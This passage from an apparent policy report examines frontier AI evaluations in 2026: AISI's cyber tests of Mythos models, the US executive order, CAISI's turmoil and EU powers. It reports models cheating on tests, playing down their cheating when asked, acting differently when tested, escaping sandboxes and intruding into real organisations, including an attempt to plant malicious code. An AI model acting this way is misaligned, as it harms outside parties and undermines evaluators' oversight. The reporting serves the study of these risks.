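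The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker with each new model. Eventually a company has to show that a model capable of serious sabotage would not attempt it, which Shevlane and colleagues had expected to be the hardest thing to test. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Claude may behave differently when it detects a test, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). Anthropic has also reported four incidents in which its models got into other organisations' computers without permission during cybersecurity tests.

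Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, publicly agreed with many of METR's November findings on the speed of research and accepted that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check. But McCandlish argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would have revealed commercial secrets and helped others to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's reviewers report in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. They could still publish their main conclusions, so the public learned that METR disagreed with parts of Anthropic's case but couldn't judge who was right.

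### Doubts among staff

Some people closest to the tests do not trust their employers to act on the results. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October 2026 and wrote that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough (quoted by thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*). He thought new rules would not be enough unless the companies' culture changed too.

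On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

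A threshold that applies only at release misses risks from internal use, since a model can sabotage or accelerate research inside a company that never releases it. Anthropic's policy partly covers this by requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. But the company doesn't have to stop using the model in the meantime.

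### What caused the decisions

The best evidence that early evaluation work mattered comes from comparing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic decided that Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 protections, but a few months later it could not rule out that Opus 4 did. If Opus 4 had clearly tested below the threshold, Anthropic's policy would have let the company release it with weaker protections. A sceptic could answer that Anthropic stopped ruling out the danger just when it had the protections ready, and the public evidence fits both explanations.

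For ChatGPT agent, the test scores probably mattered less than OpenAI's readiness to apply the safeguards, because the scores were so similar to o3's. The early work still helped by giving the company a threshold. When OpenAI published its biology study in January 2024, it did not know what size of effect would be meaningful. By July 2025 it had a written threshold with safeguards attached, so even an uncertain result could lead to action. Early tests probably contributed least to the decision on Mythos Preview, because engineers who saw a model break into real software would have recognised the danger anyway.

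The law does little to explain the two decisions of 2025, as the United States had no binding rules for frontier models at the time. Reputation is harder to rule out as a motive. Anthropic presents itself as a careful company, and OpenAI would have looked reckless if it had ignored a danger that its rival had just acted on. But reputation also depended partly on the early work, since Obsolete could accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise only because the company had published one in 2023.

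Commercial interest mostly discouraged caution. Amodei says that Anthropic's biological classifiers block enough legitimate questions that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise their models as more permissive. Thezvi accepts that Anthropic's safety measures had substantial costs but suspects that other considerations left it little choice in several cases. Caution sometimes serves a company's interests too, because a company that sells to businesses has a commercial reason to avoid a disaster.

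Selling shares may strengthen that reason. Anthropic disclosed in a prospectus that it had met its automated-research threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, whereas Anthropic's safety framework is voluntary. The opinion piece in The Korea Times proposes extending this legal requirement with rules modelled on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires managers to assess their financial controls and, at many public companies, independent auditors to verify them. Companies would have to do the same for their most important AI safety controls.

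## The first decisions by governments in 2026

Anthropic could act on what it learned about Claude Mythos Preview because it had built the model and controlled who used it. Governments had to react to a model that most of them had never tried. The British government had its own test results within a week of the model's announcement on 7 April 2026. The American government also had evaluators, but it spent much of the next few months changing who should do the testing.

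### AISI's results on Mythos Preview

AISI first gave Mythos Preview capture-the-flag challenges. It succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level ones, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each challenge tests a single skill, so AISI also used a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a company's network. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

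Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, a sample so small that its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. Opus 4.6 never finished in its 10 attempts, but if the two models were equally good, all three successes would still have come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The difference in average steps is better evidence of an advance. Even a low success rate is worrying for defenders, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success.

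That calculation assumes nobody notices the failures. AISI's range had no active defenders to notice them, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to their network. The model also failed to complete a second range, built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure revealed little about its skill with the equipment. AISI expected the scores to rise if it raised the limit of 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. The results could therefore overstate the danger to a well-defended company, and they could also understate what an attacker could do by letting the model run longer.

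### The dispute over the size of the advance

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several tests and its release had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some earlier comparisons had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and others tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

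Most of the tests in the index measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported for 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic was also giving defenders up to $100 million in free use of its models. Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools the project had already used.

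AISI's tests could not settle this part of the dispute, because the testers put the weaknesses into the systems used in its challenges and ranges. But the tests gave the British government an independent reason to believe that the model could carry out an attack, which mattered when the only other detailed evidence came from the company selling the model.

### What the British results changed

The clearest influence is in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, which two ministers sent to business leaders on 15 April (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). The letter cited AISI's testing of Mythos. It also used AISI's finding that the hacking abilities of AI models were doubling every four months, as Quinn reported for the technology site Digit. The following week Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, cited the evaluation in a letter to operators of essential services. Ofcom described Mythos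 Preview as "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities than earlier models, which is milder than AISI's "step up".

The ministers cited AISI's results in their letter, which advised companies to improve their basic security and follow official guidance. AISI recommended regular updates, strict access controls and good records of network activity. Security officials had given much the same advice before Mythos. But if AISI had found no improvement, the ministers would probably have written a calmer letter or none at all, so the results mattered to their decision. No one has published a count of the businesses that changed their plans after reading the letter, so it is unclear whether the results affected their decisions too.

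The connection with the banks is weaker. On 15 May the FCA, which regulates financial firms, joined the Bank of England and the Treasury in warning that frontier models could already outperform a skilled human hacker, faster and at lower cost. The warning came a month after AISI's results and is consistent with them, but regulators could also learn from Anthropic directly, so they might have issued it even if AISI had never tested the model. *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), a briefing by the law firm CMS, reports that Anthropic had agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, at the request of the Bank's governor.

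Government computers have also become safer. In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a central monitoring service had cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. This is a real gain, but its timing alone doesn't show that the April tests led to it.

### Executive Order 14409

In the United States, Mythos clearly influenced policy, but test results may not have. President Trump had favoured leaving AI companies alone. On 2 June he signed an order on AI and security, in which the part on frontier models deals only with hacking. Officials could have chosen that focus based on Anthropic's announcement and private briefings, and no public evidence shows that AISI's or CAISI's scores influenced the text.

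Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have reached the threshold, after consulting other officials.

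The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer can also help choose those partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not authorise any requirement for a licence, permit or clearance before release.

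The order's threshold is unusual because reaching it leads only to a request for access, whereas a company's safety framework requires a stated precaution for a model that reaches its threshold. The text leaves open what happens if the model does something alarming in the tests. The main benefit is a head start for defenders. The order also set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and an early look at a model could help officials decide what to fix first.

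A month may be too short to test the models that matter most. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. On AISI's 2024 schedule, 14 days would cover little beyond the automated tests. Thirty days would leave time for manual testing after a worrying result but could be too short for a model like Mythos Preview.

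The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps. Developers may decline to take part, and officials may define covered models too narrowly. The order also relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget request.

There is a good case for involving the NSA, whose staff break into and defend networks and can compare a model's skills with threats that civilian evaluators may not know about. Keeping the test questions secret also keeps them out of the data that companies use to train models. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded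 research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations while agencies keep the final decision. The Pentagon faced a similar choice before 1981, when the NSA's director insisted on keeping computer security testing inside his agency instead of at what is now NIST. Under the 2026 order, NIST is only one of the bodies the lead agencies must consult.

### The June shutdown

Ten days after Trump signed an order that ruled out new licences for AI models, the Commerce Department used an older power to require Anthropic to get an export licence before giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement also covered foreigners in the United States. Anthropic then took both models offline in response. An Associated Press story in Newsday described the controls as the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced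 AI.

The administration imposed the restrictions because it was alarmed by another company's claim that it could get past the safeguards on Mythos, according to an official in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Officials had already asked Anthropic to pause the release, but it had refused. The official said the restrictions should last until the government's own security systems were better protected.

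American and British evaluators were both in a position to inform that decision. CAISI had apparently tested one of the models days earlier, though reporters at Transformer found little sign that the test had influenced anyone. A British minister told the House of Lords that AISI had access to both Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Yet, by the official's own account, the strongest action any government took against a model that year followed a private company's claim. Even if that claim was accurate, a government test of the safeguards would have been easier to defend, because officials could have checked the testers' methods and whether the company had anything to gain.

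The legal basis was hard to examine too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not published the directive, which Anthropic said cited "national security authorities". De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) says that the shutdown lasted 19 days, and that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 to a limited group for two weeks before releasing it more widely. De Mooy thinks AI companies probably went along with the informal reviews because resisting would have been worse for them. Once the government had shown that it could take a model off the market in a day, its request for voluntary access was harder to refuse.

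### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework at about the time it was due. On 3 August a White House official confirmed this to reporters but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss the framework with companies the next day. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the text.

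Most of what outsiders know comes from the order and unnamed officials. The government asks for the most powerful models 30 days ahead. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the reviews would cover only the leading American models and exempt cheaper ones. The threshold, the criteria for trusted partners and the response to a bad result are unknown. The administration has also asked companies for what Trump called "tremendous self-policing", but hasn't explained how it will check that they do it.

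Semafor's columnist defends the secrecy, arguing that no one yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe, so there is no great method to hide. The columnist sees the reviews mainly as a way to give the government early warning of new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the results secret, but a weaker one for keeping the rules secret, because a company preparing a release needs to know whether its model is covered.

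De Mooy suggests a compromise from the history of export controls. For decades the government published the length of encryption key that would trigger a review but kept its methods for assessing products classified. For AI, it could publish a list of hacking abilities, or an amount of computing power, that would trigger a review. Computing power is easy to measure, but Caputo argues that it is a poor guide when developers improve a model by letting it reason for longer. A published list of abilities would work better, though companies would need their own tests to know when a model had the abilities on it.

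### What happened to CAISI

CAISI already had staff, methods and agreements with companies when the agencies began building their new process, but it had just lost its director. In April the White House asked its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times reprinted as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

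While the order was being completed, White House officials told CAISI to remove an announcement that it would work with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's AI company. In June the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect. It kept testing them internally. Some officials resented the change because they thought the new group would repeat work CAISI was already doing.

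OpenAI argued in private and in public that CAISI should have more money and responsibility. The company had good reason of its own to prefer these evaluators, because it had worked with them since the Biden administration, and a group of security officials with no published rules might be more likely to delay a release. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, worried instead that too much testing by anyone would slow American companies down.

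CAISI's second director of the year resigned after a few months. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that by November the head of NIST was also CAISI's acting director. The centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials said that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political advisers might soften or suppress inconvenient findings. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more influence and money.

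It still publishes some general guidance. On 16 October it joined the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, in issuing ten recommended practices for handling AI agents that act outside their instructions, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. This is useful to developers, but it doesn't show how a particular model performed. Businesses and researchers outside the government have lost an independent source of that information.

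Security agencies may now be running better tests of hacking than CAISI could, but the public has no way to tell. The order's process covers only hacking, while CAISI had also been looking at biological weapons, so moving authority to the security agencies could reduce the government's attention to other dangers. An evaluator that changes directors twice in a year will also find it harder to recruit and to persuade companies that an agreement will last.

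### How AISI lost access and got it back

Britain's problem began on 1 September, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a group of approved American organisations that did not include AISI. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of testing before a release. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI had been able to test Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also restricted to American organisations, so the restriction does not fully explain AISI's exclusion.

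Later that month OpenAI and Anthropic launched several more models, and Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

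A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". But AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both accounts can be true if American reviewers finished with Astra early enough for AISI to test it before release. Otherwise, the policy was newer or less consistent than the official suggested.

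The White House relented after Narayan lobbied it, according to a Telegraph report cited in LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. British officials also raised the issue of access with AI companies at a gathering the King hosted in Scotland, and at the United Nations. On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

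The interruption was short, but a few weeks' delay can leave an evaluator no chance to test a model before release. AISI can still test the model after release, as any customer can, but users will already have the model by the time it finds any problems. A customer also can't switch off a model's safeguards to see what it could do without them.

Under a voluntary arrangement, AISI needs the company to agree, and the company needs its own government not to object. Good work helps AISI persuade the company, but it gives AISI less influence over the White House, which may see even a trusted ally's early access as a security risk. Asked about access, Narayan acknowledged this limit, saying that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported. Oxford researchers had warned Parliament in July that Britain could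 not count on access, after the June shutdown showed how quickly it could change, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*.

The risk of losing access could also weaken AISI's independence, because it gives the institute a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies and officials who grant that access. There is no evidence that AISI has held anything back for this reason.

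A British law that required companies to share their models would fix only part of this. If the US government put export controls on a model, an American company could not obey both governments. It would probably obey its own government and delay selling the model in Britain. The law would be more useful in the ordinary case, where the US government has no objection and a company would prefer not to be tested.

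### What the EU can demand

European law gives evaluators much more power than AISI has. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model when a company's documents do not settle whether the company follows the rules, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing, and a scientific panel can prompt an investigation by warning the Commission about a model.

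If an evaluation raises serious and well-founded concern, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses access or ignores such a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

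| | AISI | US agencies under Order 14409 | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | Voluntary | Voluntary, up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Can require it |
| Dangers covered | Hacking, biology and others | Hacking | Any serious risk across the EU |
| Power after a bad result | None | None under the order | Can seek changes or withdrawal, backed by fines |

These powers are strongest once a company sells a model in Europe. The Commission has much less influence over a model that a company offers only to American organisations, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, or uses only internally. A company that dislikes the conditions can also release its model in Europe later than elsewhere.

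The Commission also needs skilled evaluators. It can hire outside experts for a particular case, but someone inside has to choose them, define the tests and judge whether the results justify a recall. In April the AI Office still had no lead scientific adviser to do that.

### The bills before Congress

Several American bills would give evaluators a more formal role, but Congress had not passed any of them by the start of December. The FRONTIER Act is attracting the most attention. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting it and may go ahead without its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would make companies report more safety incidents. It would also require audits and disclosure when companies use AI systems to build new ones with little human involvement, a danger that the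 executive order does not address. States could keep their own stricter AI laws.

A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would introduce independent audits, security tests for frontier models and transparency rules. De Mooy sees it as an attempt to supply the accountability that the executive order lacks. Another proposal, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would have the Commerce Department alert congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident, but would not require any tests beforehand.

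The Congressional Research Service also lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require evaluations before companies deploy certain systems. The bill mainly addresses discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, so the evaluations would do little to show whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

Independent audits would change CAISI's position only if Congress gave it a part in them. Congress could let companies hire private auditors, which would add capacity quickly but leave the auditors dependent on the companies for business. Congress could also put a public body in charge and require companies to give it access, which is closer to the European model. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants to go further and let the government halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

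The politics have shifted in favour of some kind of law. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, and more than two dozen members of both parties have formed a group on AI safety. But sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January. Trump could also veto any bill that passes. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even a united Democratic party would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

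If a bill does pass, the audits will require more staff. METR and CAISI are both small, and even AISI, which had strong political support, hired slowly at first. Congress may give companies a year or so to comply, and an agency that waited for the final text before hiring would probably not be ready in time.

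## How early tests stop working

An agency that writes its tests before a law passes may find that some no longer work when the law takes effect. Orange Book ratings went out of date because evaluators took years to finish them. AI tests can go out of date even when evaluators finish within a week, because the models improve fast. A test may become too easy, or it may stop a model before the model has shown what it can do. A model may also pass by cheating, or do harm outside the test while trying to pass.

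### Tests that become too easy

A test is saturated when models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. AISI's cyber tests have been approaching saturation at increasing speed. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. When AISI published those figures in December 2025, models still did badly on its cyber ranges. On one range with nine flags, they rarely captured the second or third. This was probably "The Last Ones", the range that Claude Mythos Preview first completed in April, since *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes that range's 32 steps as falling into nine milestones.

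AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reports that this version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", the industrial range that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (late 2025) | About 2 years |
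| Expert-level tasks | None completed (before April 2025) | 73% (April 2026) | About 1 year |
| "The Last Ones" | Few flags captured (late 2025) | 6 of 10 attempts (May 2026) | About 6 months |
| "Cooling Tower" | Never completed (April 2026) | 3 of 10 attempts (May 2026) | About 1 month |

These results suggest that the apprentice-level tasks stayed useful for at least two years and the expert-level ones for little more than one. The ranges may stay useful for less than a year, although a test that the best model fails 4 times in 10 can still measure some improvement. AISI's earliest method, questioning a chatbot, is hard to date because AISI has since run its newer tests on old models.

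An evaluator can try to predict how long a set of tasks will last. If the longest task takes an expert M hours, the best model can reliably do tasks of h hours, and h doubles every d months, then

useful life in months = d × log₂(M / h)

The longest task in AISI's main cyber suite takes 12 hours. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI thought this length was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, models would succeed 80% of the time on 12-hour tasks, and the suite would stop being useful, about 26 months after Sonnet 4.5's release. But within eight months of that release, Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take eight hours or more, on every attempt. Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI has timed few people on them, so they may be easier for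 a model than their length suggests. Even so, the 26-month forecast was more than three times too long.

AISI is now building harder ranges. It plans to add active monitoring and a real-time response to intrusions, which will make the ranges more like a well-run company's network. Scores on the new ranges will not be directly comparable with earlier scores, so AISI will have to run some older models on the new ranges to see how the two sets of scores relate.

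### Tests that stop a model too soon

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model can use on a task, which keeps tests affordable and makes scores comparable. AISI explains that small limits were reasonable at first because older models soon lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes, so a bigger budget mostly raised costs. Newer models make much better use of extra tokens.

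AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures how token limits affect test results. At a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could reliably do cyber tasks that take an expert about 2 hours. At 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to 14 hours, though this is partly an extrapolation because it slightly exceeds the longest task in the suite. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens also improved scores on software tasks by about 25%. It did not help on a set of health questions, probably because a model can run a program to see whether it works but cannot check medical advice in the same way.

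A limit does the most damage to results on long tasks. Across cyber and software tasks, AISI found that the tokens a model needs grow roughly as

tokens = k × tᵃ

where t is the time the task takes a person, k is a constant, and a is between about 0.7 and 1. A task that is ten times as long therefore needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens. No model completed "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million, which is 12 times AISI's usual limit for comparing models.

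A threshold stated in hours means little unless the company also states the token budget for the test. Suppose a company promises stronger precautions once a model can reliably do eight-hour hacking tasks. If it tests with 2.5 million tokens, the best models appear to be at two hours, two doublings short of the threshold. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the company would think it had about nine months to prepare. If it tests with 50 million tokens, the same models have already crossed the threshold.

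The token budget also affects the measured rate of progress. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the lower budget gives a doubling every 4.7 months, the higher one gives a doubling about every 2.9 months. Over a year, those rates produce a sixfold and a seventeenfold increase, respectively.

Test results depend on the software that connects a model to its tools as well as on the number of tokens used, so stating only the number of tokens is not enough. AISI's staff spent two weeks improving this software for one model and raised its score by nearly 10 percentage points. The model then needed about 13% as many tokens as before to reach a 25% success rate.

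AISI now tests leading models at several token budgets and reports how performance changes with budget. It is also looking for the budget beyond which extra tokens stop making harder tasks possible, and for ways to predict the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones. It still uses the 2.5-million-token limit for long-term comparisons. The limit makes scores too low, but without it the newest models succeed so often on the old suite that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can handle.

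### Cheating

In AISI's cyber tests, a model cheats if it breaks the rules of a task or goes outside it to get the answer, for example by searching the internet for a published solution. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model checked had attempted to cheat, and that attempts occurred in all of AISI's cyber capability evaluations. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often.

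These are minimum figures, because AISI used another AI model to search the records of each run and that model misses some cases. AISI's staff also read the records before publishing any capability result. As far as AISI knows, no successful cheating has inflated its published scores, though it cannot rule out cheating that nobody noticed. Asking the models does not solve the problem, because when AISI's testers asked them about their attempts, they described them as wrong less than half the time.

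OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of its runs, which could have raised its score by up to 12.6 percentage points if nobody had checked. Cheating can distort results much more when an estimate depends on a few long tasks. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it could complete half the time, and got three very different estimates.

| How METR counted attempts to cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
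|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as failures can make the estimate too low, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. For a dangerous capability, a higher estimate is more cautious. METR did not consider any of the three figures reliable. It relied instead on other scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals.

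Checking for cheating also delays the results. And models may behave differently when they detect a test, so even an honest score can mislead.

### Tests that reached real people and companies

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to The Indian Express, the models took the answers to the test in an attempt to cheat.

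The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, involving six runs, in which a model got into a real organisation's systems. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup error had left it on. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had been able to contact had not noticed anything.

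Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in records that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. In July it had mostly blamed the setup, because the models had described the real systems as part of a simulation. After a closer study, it concluded that the models had also disregarded evidence that the systems were real and pursued their task recklessly. Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe.

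On 28 July, AISI discovered that agents in its own tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber challenge, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent used invented identities to try to get malicious code into a real open-source project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the discovery and has found no resulting harm.

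AISI's rate of 1 run in 12 is not comparable with Anthropic's 1 in about 23,500. Anthropic counted successful intrusions across a wide range of tests, while AISI counted any unauthorised action in a single challenge. For that challenge, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards. Errors in the instructions had also made some of AISI's runs appear impossible to solve within the rules.

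AISI decided to allow internet access when models were weaker, and admits that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. The safety arrangements around a test can therefore go out of date along with its questions. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time. It is also adding finer controls on that access, monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checks that each task has a permitted solution.

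Anthropic paused its cyber tests of unreleased models while it strengthened them. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that new software blocks attempts to leave a test environment, ends the run and alerts a person. Outside evaluators who test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards must keep those tests off the internet by default, check the setup beforehand, and tell the model exactly what is out of bounds. METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently, initially for eight weeks.

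These precautions have drawbacks. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. A test without it may therefore understate what a model can do, as a test with a small token budget does. Irregular also says that evaluators typically have 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, which leaves little time for extra checks.

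Narayan, the British AI minister, told The Indian Express that AISI had caught the behaviour quickly, and that finding it was what AISI was set up to do. That is partly fair, since the public learned of a real danger from models tested in a form that nobody could buy. But AISI's general security monitoring took three days to pick up the activity, and a careful stranger stopped the most serious attempt.

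Evaluators have since begun testing for this behaviour in simulations. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. In September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted similar unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Do early tests create false confidence?

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. For example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws in one test. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them after several. Companies also hope that tests will detect weaker forms of a dangerous ability first, but Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this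 early warning will come, because the weaker and stronger forms could appear together.

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that the problem gets worse as tests age. Once developers know how others will judge their models, they start to optimise for the test, and scores can rise without a matching gain in ability or safety. Gasser and colleagues add that a single overall score invites overconfidence because it hides weaknesses in particular areas. They want every major set of tests to expire unless someone shows that it still measures what it should.

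AISI accepts that its tests are imprecise but argues that a long series of them still shows the direction of progress. Its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model it leaves out. METR's results on a different set of tasks, in software, imply 4.2 months. Two teams would be unlikely to get such similar results if the trend came only from quirks in one set of questions. AISI has also used the series as a warning, telling businesses to improve their defences soon.

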